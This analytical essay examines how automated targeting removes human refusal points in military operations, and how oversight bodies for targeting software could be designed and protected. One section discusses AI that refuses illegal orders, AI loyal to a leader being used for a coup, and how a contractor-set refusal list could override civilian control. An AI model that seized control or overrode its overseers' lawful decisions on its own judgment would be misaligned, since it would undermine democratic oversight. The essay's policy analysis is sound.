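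The argument for obedience is convincing when officers dispute a policy, but much weaker when they dispute a fact. Officers who refuse to fight Iran because they think the war is a mistake put their own judgment above the government's. Pointing out that a targeted building is a school doesn't do this, because nobody in the government had decided to attack a school.

### Petrov, Perroots and Thompson

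On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet centre that monitored early-warning satellites. The system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov knew that the system was new and unreliable, and he had learned to expect a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles. The computer could not take either fact into account. Ground radar showed nothing, though it could not yet have detected missiles so far away. He reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered it.

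Petrov spared Soviet leaders a report that an attack was under way, when they would have had only minutes to decide how to respond. He is often called the man who prevented a nuclear war, which overstates his role. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. He was not certain it was false, and later put the odds at about even.

Six weeks later, during Able Archer 83, Leonard Perroots was the general in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe. When Soviet air forces went on alert, his commander asked whether to raise American readiness, and Perroots advised against it because the evidence was too weak.

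The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that Perroots had not understood what the Soviets feared, although he is sometimes credited with doing so, and called his advice "fortuitous, if ill-informed." But he knew that his own side was running an exercise and that the reports did not justify a change of alert. A system built to match each Soviet alert with an American one would not have allowed for that second judgment. In 1989, shortly before he retired, he complained in a letter to the Board and others that the intelligence agencies had never properly examined the episode. If historians such as Miles are right about Able Archer, a higher American alert might not have led to war.

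Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson did much more than advise. On 16 March 1968 he was flying a helicopter over My Lai, where US soldiers had gone to find a Viet Cong unit. Probasco and Jang (2025) recount in *Military AI* that the helicopter had taken no fire, that Thompson saw no sign of enemy fighters, and that the people below appeared to be civilians. The intelligence behind the attack was wrong, and headquarters could not see what was happening. Lieutenant William Calley, who was there and could see the victims, told Thompson to mind his own business.

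Thompson landed at My Lai between the soldiers and a group of villagers. He told his crew to shoot the Americans if they fired on him or the villagers, and he had other helicopters fly the group to safety. He also reported the killing by radio and in person, which helped bring about an order to stop it. The soldiers killed between 175 and 500 people. The Army then covered up the massacre until another soldier, Ronald Ridenhour, wrote to members of Congress and other officials a year later. In 1998, the Army gave Thompson a medal for his heroism at My Lai.

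### How one refusal affects another

Thompson's crew backed him, and some experimental evidence suggests that such support matters. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The volunteers did not know the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers (65%) continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

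In another version, each volunteer worked alongside two actors who posed as fellow volunteers. One actor refused to continue at 150 volts and the other at 210. Only 4 of 40 volunteers (10%) then went to the maximum voltage. Most volunteers were apparently able to refuse, but did so only after others had shown that it was possible.

Milgram's volunteers were civilians in a laboratory, and the experimenter had no power to punish them. Some later said they had suspected that the shocks were fake. Soldiers have stronger reasons to obey, including loyalty to each other and fear of a court-martial, though they also have training in the law that the volunteers lacked. Seeing one person refuse may also influence people less than seeing two refuse. When Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009, 70% of volunteers were ready to go past 150 volts, compared with 63% of those who had seen one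 actor refuse. The difference was too small to rule out chance.

Surveys of American troops are more encouraging, although they measure only what people expect to do. In June 2025 Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso of the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty service members. About 80% said they understood a duty to disobey illegal orders, while 9% said they would obey any order. Many of those who gave examples of orders they would refuse mentioned harming civilians. An order to massacre villagers is easy to recognise as illegal, but few people would recognise that an order to strike a mislabelled building was illegal. The survey did not measure how many of the 80% would check the label.

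### What automation removes

Suppose an unlawful strike requires 20 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 take part is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one refusal is about 64%. If software replaces 18 of them, that chance falls to 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, even if the remaining two are just as conscientious as before.

Treating refusals as independent is a simplification, because people on the same staff share training, a commander and usually the same target file. Suppose that half the time the file doesn't show the problem and nobody refuses, and the other half each person has a 10% chance of refusing. The average is still 5% per person, but the chance of at least one refusal among 20 people falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.90²⁰), or 44%. Refusals can also spread, as they did in Milgram's experiment, which makes the strike more likely to stop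 but doesn't make the first refusal more likely.

People also refuse lawful orders by mistake. The last column of the table assumes that each person would do so 1% of the time.

| People needed (invented numbers) | Unlawful order: at least one refusal, independent | Unlawful order: at least one refusal, shared file | Lawful order: at least one mistaken refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 44% | 18% |
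| 2 | 10% | 10% | 2% |

A smaller staff would therefore have the benefit of interrupting fewer lawful operations. A mistaken refusal over a fixed site may cause an hour's delay, but when troops are waiting for help it could lead to deaths. If the missiles in 1983 had been real, Petrov's report of a false alarm would have used up several of the few minutes Soviet leaders had to respond. So a refusal should prompt a quick review by someone who can see the evidence, rather than automatically cancel the operation.

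The people who remain may also be further from the act. In another version of Milgram's experiment, the volunteer did a secondary task while an actor gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 volunteers stayed to the end. A soldier who confirms that a data feed is working is in a similar position.

An officer's power to stop an operation depends on whether the operation needs that officer. Ronen Bergman's *Rise and Kill First* (2018) describes an Israeli intelligence lieutenant who in 2003 had to confirm that people were inside a building before the air force bombed it. He believed the aim was to kill whoever happened to be there, so he withheld the confirmation. The strike did not go ahead, and the army removed him from his post. The air force would not have needed his confirmation if a sensor had supplied it.

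Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, suspect that automation also weakens the judgment of officers who stay. The two instructors at the US Army's staff school draw on Aristotle, who held that people learn to judge well by practising. A commander who keeps deferring to software, even good software, gets less practice. They still think it would be imprudent to ignore useful tools. They argue philosophically and offer no measurements, but a force could test their claim by having officers regularly plan without the software and comparing their decisions over time.

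### The lawmakers' video

Refusal also depends on whether troops believe they are allowed to refuse. On 18 November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or intelligence agencies, told service members and intelligence officers in a 90-second video not to follow illegal orders. Two days later Trump called the video seditious behaviour punishable by death, according to The Dispute Index's *Trump's 'Seditious Six' prosecution post and the lawmakers' replies* (2026). The FBI sought interviews with the six.

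The Pentagon investigated only Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain. Hegseth said Kelly was the only one who had formally retired from the military and was therefore under the department's jurisdiction, according to Fox News' *Federal judge blocks Pentagon from demoting Mark Kelly over controversial military video*. In January 2026 Hegseth censured Kelly for having "counseled disobedience" and began proceedings that could have reduced his rank and pension, and Kelly sued.

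The administration has lost at each stage so far. On 10 February a grand jury in Washington declined to indict the lawmakers. Two days later Judge Richard Leon, whom George W. Bush had appointed, blocked the censure and the proceedings. His preliminary injunction means he found Kelly likely to win but did not finally decide the case. The government appealed, and at the hearing in May two of the three judges seemed to favour Kelly. One of them, Nina Pillard, pointed out that the Naval Academy teaches the same lesson. The third, Karen Henderson, seemed more sympathetic to the government. Law360's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth, et al* (2026) reports that the judges clashed over whether Kelly had told troops to disobey *lawful* orders.

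In mid-September the injunction was still in force and the appeal had not been decided, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026), a celebrity-news report based on court documents. On 12 November Trump asked on social media whether the six lawmakers would ever be prosecuted. The Justice Department did not say whether it would try again. A week later five of the six said they stood by the video, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *Elissa Slotkin, DOJ attorney clash in latest dispute over oversight remarks*.

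The government's concern about discipline has some basis. As Cole notes, the video never said which orders might be illegal, and it appeared while troops were carrying out contested missions at sea and in American cities. A soldier could have taken it as a warning about all of those missions. But the lawmakers were repeating a rule that binds every service member, and punishing people for stating that rule makes the military's own training on it harder to believe.

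Even a final victory for Kelly would do little for officers on active duty, because Leon's reasoning depends on Kelly being retired. Courts have let the military punish serving members for speech the military considers insubordinate, and Leon found that no federal court had extended such limits on speech to retirees. An officer who works with targeting software every day knows more about its mistakes than a retired captain does, but has much less freedom to describe them in public.

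### Protecting a serving officer who objects

Serving officers depend on internal channels, which can fail. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it urgent and credible. Protection against retaliation can also come too late. The Government Accountability Office found in 2015 that the Pentagon's inspector general took an average of 526 days to investigate service members' claims of retaliation, well over the target of 180.

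Officers who object first need a reporting channel whose staff do not work for the command that uses the software. Those staff need clearance to open the target file and the authority to demand an answer. Existing inspectors general could do this job, but Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them, which is a reason to also let officers send the same objection to a congressional committee.

The deadline for answering an objection has to depend on how soon the harm could happen. The 21 days allowed for an urgent concern may be reasonable for a complaint about a surveillance programme, but in the war with Iran, US forces hit about 340 targets a day. At that rate they would have struck about 7,100 more before the deadline. An objection to a fixed target should take it off the strike list at once, and the outside office should have to answer within perhaps 24 hours. In an emergency, the commander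 could override the hold by signing a statement of the reason. The commander could strike a mobile target without waiting, and the office would review the objection afterwards. Someone could abuse this by objecting to every target, but the office would soon notice and could let a commander ignore repeated objections that contain no new facts.

Confidentiality becomes harder as automation shrinks the staff. An anonymous objection from a team of 20 could have come from any of them, but in a team of two, each member knows who made it and a commander has an even chance of guessing correctly. One remedy is to have every operator record a brief judgment on every recommendation, such as "agree," "unsure" or "disagree," with a reason for the last two, so that objecting becomes an ordinary part of the work. The outside office would hold the names, and the commander would see only the reasons. A busy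 operator may still tick "agree" without thinking. In a very small team, the commander may also work out who objected, so protection against retaliation still matters.

These judgments should go into a lasting record that shows:

- the recommendation, the software version and the evidence the operator saw
- the objection, and when the operator made it
- the answer, the name of the person who gave it, and what they checked
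- what investigators later learned about the target

The HALO Act would require records of what operators do. Recording the answer to an objection is just as important, because without it an investigator can't tell whether anyone considered the objection. The record should also be attached to the target's file so that, unlike the 2019 note about Minab, it reappears whenever someone opens the file.

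### Software that refuses

If automation removes people who might have refused, the software could be made to refuse instead. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor," a component that would block a robot's weapon unless the attack satisfied coded rules drawn from the law of armed conflict. A person could override it, but only by explicitly taking responsibility.

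More recent proposals also address the abuse of power at home. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders have always needed many people's cooperation to seize power, and that AI systems loyal to one leader could replace those people. They want military AI to be unable to help with a coup. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues more generally that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal instructions, even from the people the agents work for.

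Probasco and Jang imagine a "Thompson drone" over a future My Lai, which could serve as a tool, a coach or an enforcer. As a tool, it would only relay pictures. As a coach, it would warn the soldiers that they were attacking civilians, but they could ignore it. As an enforcer, it would leave them no choice, for instance by threatening to shoot, as Hugh Thompson did. A drone that reported to a higher headquarters would fall between coach and enforcer, because the soldiers could still ignore it but would know that someone might hold them to account. Probasco and Jang considered such a drone impossible in 2025 but increasingly plausible, and they do not recommend building an enforcer.

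There are good reasons to be cautious about software that can refuse to attack. Whether a person is a civilian or an attack is proportionate often depends on facts that a camera can't show. An enemy who learned what makes the software refuse could imitate it, for example by having fighters carry children's clothes or water jugs. A drone that fired on its own side because it misjudged the situation would be worse than no drone.

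Software that refuses orders can also weaken civilian control. If a contractor decides which orders the software will refuse, its engineers can block a policy that voters chose, and engineers are even harder to remove than generals. A legislature should therefore write the list of refusals and keep it short. The list could cover acts that are illegal in almost any circumstances, such as firing on people who have clearly surrendered or helping to detain legislators. In less clear cases, the software should warn its users and record their response.

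Software would also refuse differently from a group of people. If 20 AI agents run the same model on the same data and always give the same answer, the chance that any of them refuses stays at 5% when each has a 5% chance, and adding more agents doesn't raise it. In practice the answers would sometimes differ, since Jensen and colleagues found that models can change their advice when asked again. But a mistaken refusal could still stop many units at once. A commander who dislikes a refusal can also have the model retrained, possibly overnight and without the public knowing, while changing the minds of 20 officers would be much harder. Any change to the list should therefore need approval from outside the command.

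For now, the coach is the most defensible of the three roles, provided that its warnings also reach someone outside the unit. Calley ignored a person shouting at him, so he would probably have ignored a message from a drone. But Hugh Thompson's reports helped bring about the order to stop, after the soldiers had been killing for hours. A drone might have sent pictures of the killing to headquarters within minutes, though an officer there would still have had to look at them and order the soldiers to stop.

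## Choosing the powers of a permanent oversight body

Someone outside the command has to follow up an officer's objection, retest an updated model and question a planner's penalty for delay. These jobs recur every month, so they suit a permanent body better than an occasional inquiry. A government setting one up has seven things to decide:

- who may start an inquiry
- what the body may see
- when it acts
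- whether it can advise, delay, veto or publish
- who appoints and removes its members
- who pays for it
- who must answer it, and by when

### Four working models

Germany created its Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces in 1956. The commissioner protects soldiers' basic rights and helps parliament supervise the forces. According to a Bundestag history, the post was a compromise reached after the governing majority rejected a new kind of no-confidence vote.

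In the United Kingdom, senior judges known as Judicial Commissioners must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants. Their office, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), also inspects how agencies use their powers.

The Netherlands has two bodies that oversee its intelligence services. The TIB decides whether a minister's permission to use intrusive powers, such as hacking, is lawful before the services use them. It has two members with long judicial experience and one technical expert. The CTIVD reviews the services' operations while they are under way and after they end.

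The US Defense Department's inspector general audits programmes and investigates fraud, waste and abuse. No member of the armed forces may hold the post.

| Body | When it mainly acts | Strongest power | Who appoints it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German commissioner | Afterwards | Investigate and report to parliament | Parliament |
| UK commissioners | Before, with later inspections | Refuse a warrant | Prime minister |
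| Dutch TIB | Before | Refuse permission | Government, from parliament's nominations |
| Dutch CTIVD | During and after | Publish findings; binding rulings on some matters | Government, from parliament's nominations |
| US inspector general | Afterwards | Investigate and report | President, with the Senate's consent |

None of these bodies approves targeting software. The British and Dutch bodies oversee surveillance, and the German commissioner's mandate concerns soldiers rather than the people they attack. Much of what the surveillance reviewers have learned still applies to military AI, because they also handle secrets, hear only the agency's side and have to understand technology that keeps changing.

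But targeting leaves less time for review than surveillance does. A surveillance warrant usually runs for months, so a week's review is tolerable, while a mobile target may be gone within the hour. An overseer of targeting should therefore approve versions of the software and the rules for using them, and leave individual strikes to commanders and their legal advisers. A strike also cannot be reversed, so it has no remedy equivalent to destroying unlawfully collected data.

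Suppose an armed force uses software that recommends 10,000 targets a month and that the contractor updates on the first of every month. The numbers and time limits in this example are invented.

### Who may start an inquiry

If only a minister or a parliamentary majority can start an inquiry, the oversight body will rarely investigate anything that would embarrass them. If it can act only on complaints, it will learn mostly about harm that someone inside the force has noticed and dares to report. People who live beside a building wrongly placed on a target list can't complain before a strike, because they don't know about the list.

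The German commissioner can act on parliament's instructions or independently, for instance after a visit or a soldier's letter. But under a Bundestag committee's text of an amending law, the commissioner does not act on a matter once the Defence Committee has taken it up. This avoids duplicate inquiries, although a committee could take up a matter and then do little about it.

The CTIVD has more freedom. According to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, parliament can request an inquiry but cannot insist on one, though the CTIVD usually agrees. In September 2025, without waiting for a scandal, it announced an exploratory inquiry into the services' use of AI. The idea came from its continuing review of their data systems. In the UK, the prime minister can also direct the commissioner to investigate, and did so in September 2025, according to IPCO.

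For the monthly system, the body should be able to open any inquiry itself. A quarter of the legislature's defence committee should also be able to demand one, so that the governing party cannot block it. An operator's objection should also be enough to open one. The German commissioner does not process anonymous letters, and the same rule could work here if the body keeps the operator's name from the command. If every inquiry in the first two years has begun with a press report, the body either lacks the power to look for problems or isn't using it.

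### What the body may see

An oversight body with full access to an agency's information can check what the agency tells it, but giving the body only summaries better protects secrets. The CTIVD, which oversees the Dutch intelligence and security services, has direct access to all relevant information and systems. The services' staff must answer its questions, under oath if necessary, and it can hire outside experts.

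Other overseers depend on a minister's cooperation. The German defence ministry's regulation on the commissioner, *Wehrbeauftragtenangelegenheiten* (2014), allows the commissioner to demand files and visit units unannounced. The minister can refuse only for compelling reasons of secrecy. In Britain, IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records that the foreign secretary denied the commissioner certain documents in 2023, the first such refusal by any public authority. The commissioner challenged the decision and received the documents in September 2024.

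The American limits are wider. The U.S. Code's *Inspectors General* chapter generally bars the head of an agency from stopping an inspector general's investigation. A separate section on the Defense Department, in the Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, makes an exception for inquiries that need information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence and certain other security matters. The defence secretary may stop such an inquiry, or block access to the information, after deciding that national security requires it. The inspector general must tell the responsible committees of Congress within 30 days, and the secretary then has another 30 days to send them the reasons.

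There is a case for this power, since an audit during an operation could expose the plan, and the secretary is responsible for the operation. But nearly any serious inquiry into targeting software would need operational plans or intelligence. The deadlines are also so long that, at the pace of the war with Iran, US forces could carry out thousands of strikes before Congress received the secretary's reasons. A better rule would let the secretary postpone access for up to 14 days and require the defence committees' agreement for any longer delay.

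For the monthly system, access should cover:

- every model version, stored so that the body can run it again
- all test results, including failed tests, and the contractor's list of known defects
- the prompts and settings that shaped a recommendation
- logs of what operators saw, how long they looked and what they decided
- rejected options, meaning targets the software filtered out and those the staff dropped

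The list of defects is included because of a Dutch case. In 2025 the TIB rejected a military intelligence request to hack a system because the request did not describe the technical risks. The TIB concluded that without this description neither the minister nor the committee could judge whether the operation was proportionate. It already knew that some risks had been identified, and a reviewer who did not know this might have approved the request.

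Contracts can block an oversight body's right of access. Toh points out that Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the US Army. The defence act of December 2025 directs intelligence agencies to draft model contract terms on rights to technical data, but does not require them to use those terms. The contract for the monthly system should therefore give the oversight body the same access as the force. An agency could also avoid review by not calling a tool AI. IPCO has dealt with this by defining its remit to include AI features in ordinary office software.

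A simple way to test the oversight body's access is to ask it to reproduce one recommendation from last month. If it can't, it is relying on someone else's account.

### When the body acts

Prior review can prevent harm, but the reviewers see only plans and test results. Later reviewers can see what happened, but by then people may already have been harmed. In the Netherlands, a temporary law on countries with offensive cyber programmes has, since July 2024, replaced the TIB's prior approval of some steps in hacking operations with binding CTIVD oversight during the operations.

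Approvals that expire have some of the advantages of both. A Dutch permission usually lasts three months, and the TIB considers the results when the services ask to renew it. It has used these reviews to question the interception of internet cables, which has so far produced little relevant information for the amount of data collected. Approval of the monthly system could likewise lapse after six months unless the force shows how the system performed in use.

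The body can't examine every update equally closely, so it needs to sort them.

| Change in the monthly update | Review |
|---|---|
| New kind of target, new region or new source of data | Approval beforehand |
| New underlying model, or a new threshold for recommending a target | Approval beforehand |
| Operators see less evidence, fewer alternatives or a shorter review step | Approval beforehand |
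| An error rate above a limit set in the legal review | Approval beforehand |
| Retraining on newer data from approved sources, with all tests passed | Notice, then sampling |
| Bug fixes and display changes that hide nothing | Notice, then sampling |
| Security patches | Notice, then occasional sampling |

The contractor will be tempted to describe a large change as a bug fix, so the body can run the old and new versions of the system on the same 1,000 past cases. If more than 20 recommendations differ, the update needs approval, whatever the contractor calls it.

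Random sampling catches common faults but often misses rare ones. Suppose reviewers check a random 300 of the month's 10,000 recommendations, which takes 100 hours at 20 minutes each. If 1% of the recommendations are wrong, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong recommendation. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance falls to 26%. The body should take a second, larger sample of recommendations for sites near homes, schools and hospitals, where a rare error could kill the most people.

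Reviewers also need evidence from outside the system, as the Minab entry showed. Annett and Giordano warn in *Losing the Loop* (2026) that a force may judge a strike using the same data systems that recommended it, and so infer the outcome instead of observing it.

### Advice, delay, veto and publication

Giving a body only the power to advise leaves responsibility with the minister, who can be voted out, but the minister can ignore the advice. In December 2023 the CTIVD told the heads of the Dutch intelligence services that some of their cybersecurity partnerships with companies had no legal basis. It told the ministers in April 2024. They disagreed, so in February 2025 it wrote to parliament. The services then said they were drafting rules for the partnerships and promised to have them ready in early 2026, more than two years after the first warning. When a body makes the same recommendation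 year after year, the power to advise is probably too weak on its own.

A veto gets faster results. In 2025 the TIB ruled on 4,615 requests and found 206 unlawful, or 4.5%. Nearly 70% of those passed after the services revised them, for example by narrowing their use of the power, but 60 did not. So the veto mainly made the services improve their requests.

The overseer can also make mistakes, which an appeal can correct. Under the temporary law, ministers can appeal a TIB refusal to the Council of State, the highest administrative court. The defence minister did so once in 2025 and won, because the TIB had misunderstood what the permission covered. The court ordered the TIB to decide again. The TIB now writes longer decisions in case of an appeal, so some of its reviews under that law take longer.

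Publication puts pressure on an agency without taking over its decisions, but the pressure is weaker if the government controls what is published. In Britain, the prime minister decides, in consultation with the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), whether IPCO's annual report can appear in full. IPCO submitted its report for 2024 on 24 July 2025, and Parliament published it on 16 December, almost a year after the period it covers.

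In the example, the body should be able to veto updates that need prior approval, and to suspend a version for 72 hours if sampling reveals a serious fault. On everything else it should only advise. During a suspension or appeal, the force would keep using the last approved version. If that version has the fault too, the staff would prepare targets without the software. The body should publish its own reports, with a secret annex for cleared legislators, as the TIB does. It should have no veto over individual strikes, for the same reason that American legal advisers have none.

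### The emergency exception

Dutch ministers can give oral permission if a service needs to act within seven days and can't wait for the normal procedure. The service starts at once and must submit a written request without delay. If the TIB then finds the permission unlawful, the service has to destroy everything it collected.

Because a force can't undo a strike, the exception for targeting software should be narrower. Suppose the enemy starts disguising missile launchers as fuel trucks, and only the newest version can tell them apart. The defence minister could approve that version immediately, on these conditions:

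1. The minister signs a statement of the danger, and the body receives the full file within 24 hours.
2. The force uses the version only in a named area and only against mobile military targets, since fixed sites can wait.
3. A person confirms each target from a source the software did not use.
4. The body decides within three days of receiving the file. Permission lapses if the file is late.
5. If the body refuses, the force returns to the previous version and rechecks every target still on the list. The body also examines the strikes already made.

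Usage figures will reveal an emergency exception that is too loose. The Dutch services used theirs for 2.9% of requests in 2025, down from 5.7% in 2023. In Britain, about 14% of targeted warrants for interception or hacking in 2024 were urgent (829 of 6,086). The two countries define urgency differently, and the British figure includes police work on cases such as kidnappings, so Britain's higher share does not prove abuse. A rising share within one country would still need explaining. Emergency procedures are also more prone to ordinary mistakes. IPCO's *Report published on oversight and use of investigatory powers* mentions an error by the Home Office, the British interior ministry, in signing out-of-hours warrants in 2021.

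### Appointment, money and answers

An executive that appoints its own overseer can choose someone who understands the work, but it can also choose someone unlikely to challenge it. Parliamentary appointment reduces that risk but may reward party loyalty. Whether terms are renewable also matters. IPCO (2025) announced that the prime minister had reappointed three judges for another three years. Renewable terms help keep experienced members but give them a reason to avoid displeasing whoever reappoints them.

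For the monthly system, the legislature could choose a judge, a software engineer and a former targeting officer as members by a two-thirds vote, each for a single seven-year term. They would need to outlast a change of government, which a US inspector general may not, because the president can remove one by giving Congress written reasons 30 days beforehand. A body is badly chosen if all its members come from the force or if none of them can understand a test result.

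The budget raises a similar problem. The British home secretary signs many of the warrants that IPCO reviews and also sets its funding, which fell by about 4% to £15.31 million for 2025/26. IPCO has warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. The Dutch prime minister's ministry, which runs neither of the country's two intelligence services, funds the TIB. The TIB's 2025 budget was €2.15 million, or about €466 for each request it decided.

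A legislature could fund the body directly and tie its budget to its workload, since the force decides how many updates to submit. A growing backlog, or sampling that shrinks while the system expands, would be an early sign that the body is underfunded.

A named person should have the duty to answer. When the German commissioner writes to a military office, the head of that office normally has to sign the final reply. The regulation gives these matters priority but sets no deadline. In the example, the head of the targeting staff would have 24 hours to answer an objection about a fixed target and seven days to answer a question about a software version. The minister would have 30 days to respond to a report. If an answer about a version were late, the body could suspend that version. Without such rules, the body would soon receive replies from a press office or promises to respond later.

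### Secrecy, speed and capture

Security officials rightly object that every reviewer is another person who could leak, but the body can be small. The TIB handles its caseload with 17 staff, in a secure area that only they can enter. The contractor's engineers already see the software, and most reviews of an update need past cases rather than plans for the next attack. The body can wait until an operation ends to examine its strikes, unless an objection or a serious fault requires it to look sooner.

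The objection that oversight is too slow is strongest when the enemy adapts quickly. The TIB decides about 96% of requests within a week of the minister's permission. If the oversight body had a one-week limit, an update due on 1 March would go into use by 8 March, and the force would have the previous version until then. It would still receive twelve updates a year. But if the body misses its deadline, the update should wait, because automatic approval would reward a force for overwhelming the body with paperwork. The minister could use the emergency procedure if waiting became dangerous.

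Capture, in which an overseer comes to share the agency's outlook, is harder to rule out. British judges refused 9 of 6,095 applications for targeted interception or hacking in 2024, about 0.15%, while the TIB refused 4.5%. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* attributes similarly low figures the year before to careful applications and rigorous judges. That may be right, but an overseer who approved nearly everything out of habit would also have a low refusal rate.

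A higher refusal rate doesn't prove independence either. More than a quarter of the TIB's refusals to the civilian service, the AIVD, were for avoidable errors such as missing information, which the TIB partly blames on weaker legal checks inside that service. In another case, the TIB expected that it would have to reject the renewal of an operation that had run for years. To avoid a harmful interruption, it suggested that the service also apply under the older law. It then rejected the original request and approved the second one. An overseer that helps an agency find a lawful route has to be careful not to become its adviser.

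Capture would be less likely if different people did the approving and the sampling. The CTIVD can see how the Dutch services use powers that the TIB has approved. Both bodies want to merge so that a single overseer can follow an operation from beginning to end, and the government plans to merge them in a new law expected in 2028. A single body could also follow the monthly system from beginning to end while keeping separate teams for approval and sampling. The sampling team could suspend a version without the approving team's consent, and would publish how often it found a serious fault in an update the other team had passed. Tests with planted errors could show whether either team had stopped checking properly.

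## Protecting a check from removal

A government can usually weaken an oversight body it dislikes without abolishing it, by cutting its staff and money, dismissing the person in charge, or reclassifying its work as a danger to operations. The United States has done all three since January 2025, and officials gave reasons each time.

### A programme that nobody formally abolished

In August 2022, after two decades of mistaken strikes in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, the Department of Defense adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm. It placed specialists in the commands that run military operations around the world. Bowman's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* describes how they watched who entered and left a building, to tell a headquarters from a school, and asked whether a smaller bomb would be enough.

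The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) describes the programme's history in an evaluation published on 13 May. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions. Twenty-six actions were due by the end of fiscal 2022, 73 in 2023, 24 in 2024 and the last 10 by the end of fiscal 2025, on 30 September. Congress requires the department to have a policy on civilian casualties, with a senior civilian official responsible for it, and to operate the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains staff and collects lessons and data. The law did not require most of the programme's other posts.

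By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives (an appendix to the evaluation lists only six) and partly completed the rest. "Mostly complete" was a generous label, because it could apply to an action when just over half of the responsible offices were only on track. The programme also had problems that predated the Trump administration. Its steering committee did not decide which office was responsible for each action until December 2024. Earlier that year GAO had recommended that the plan have measurable goals, but the department declined to set any, so when the programme came under attack, its defenders had little data on whether it had saved lives.

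In February 2025 the department's acting policy chief and the Army's civilian leadership separately proposed to Hegseth that he eliminate or sharply reduce the centre. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires it, and in June its budget plan cut posts across the programme. As of April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision.

The programme broke down anyway. The steering committee stopped meeting. The Army stopped funding a civilian harm database that was due on 1 October 2025, although users who had tested it found it unusable. An official at one command said the command had lost most of its specialists by March 2025, and an official at another did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. By July the inspector general had downgraded all 11 objectives to "at risk", and the department had not fully completed any of them by the end of the fiscal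 year.

The proposals had much the same effect as an abolition order, but nobody had to sign one. Legislators had no order to oppose, and officials in each office could say they were only waiting for instructions.

### The commanders' poll

Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, reports that Hegseth asked the senior commanders in early 2025 for their opinion on three options: cut 65% of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or end the programme. Nine commanders chose the 65% cut. The other two, responsible for nuclear weapons and cyber operations, rejected all three and asked him to keep the full programme.

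In the poll, nine of the 11 accepted the mildest cut on offer, though the result is sometimes described as unanimous opposition to any cut. The poll had no option for leaving the programme alone, so their answers do not show that they wanted a cut. Central Command pressed to keep all 16 of its specialists and said it needed at least nine. It warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets.

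The Army's leaders called the programme redundant. In *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025), one official described the centre's absorption into Army policy offices as streamlining, but another called it "strategic sidelining." Current and former officials told ProPublica that Hegseth considered the programme "woke" and at odds with maximum lethality. An elected administration may decide that commanders need fewer specialists, but Central Command objected on grounds of accuracy and had told Hegseth's staff that the programme made its forces more lethal.

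### Counting the staff who remain

Published staff counts differ. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, by an author from the Center for Civilians in Conflict, uses that group's research. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) provides the centre's own figures. A Stimson Center (2024) report gives a total of 166 posts before the cuts, nearly all of them filled.

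| Source | Group counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Security | Whole programme | More than 160 | About 10% of original size |
| Defense One | Whole programme | A little under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Bowman | Whole programme | More than 150 | About two dozen |
| Department of War | Centre | About 40 | 9 |
| Just Security | Centre | Nearly 40 | 7 |
| Defense One | Central Command team | 16 | 1 |
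| Just Security | Central Command team | About 10 | 1 |

Some of the differences probably come from definitions. The centre's nine remaining staff were seven civilians and two service members, so a count of seven may include only the civilians. Programme totals depend on whether they include people with other duties. The Joint Staff, for example, told the inspector general that it had only two dedicated posts. But every row shows a cut of more than three quarters. The department's own report calls the centre's loss "approximately two thirds", although a fall from 40 to nine is 78%.

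As its staff shrank, the centre developed an AI assistant to help military staff analyse information about civilians in an area of operations. The prototype drew on the centre's guidance, and a pilot version connected it to Maven. In an Army exercise, the assistant cut the time staff needed to validate this information by 97%. Three other Army headquarters asked for access.

This work is useful because a command with one specialist needs help, but the Department of War report gives no figure for the assistant's accuracy. Faster validation also cannot replace a person with the standing to dispute a target. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the centre still had nine people in July, and that two officials said the department prevented them from investigating major incidents such as the strike on the Minab school.

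Central Command's testimony in May 2026 suggests that it struggled to keep up with reports of civilian harm. According to Just Security, Admiral Cooper told senators that his command had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend assessing the reports and that only the reported strike in Minab matched an American one. He may have been right, but a weekend is a short time to examine nearly 40 incidents. The testimony doesn't prove that the cuts caused civilian deaths, because the pace and scale of the campaign also mattered.

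### Partial restoration

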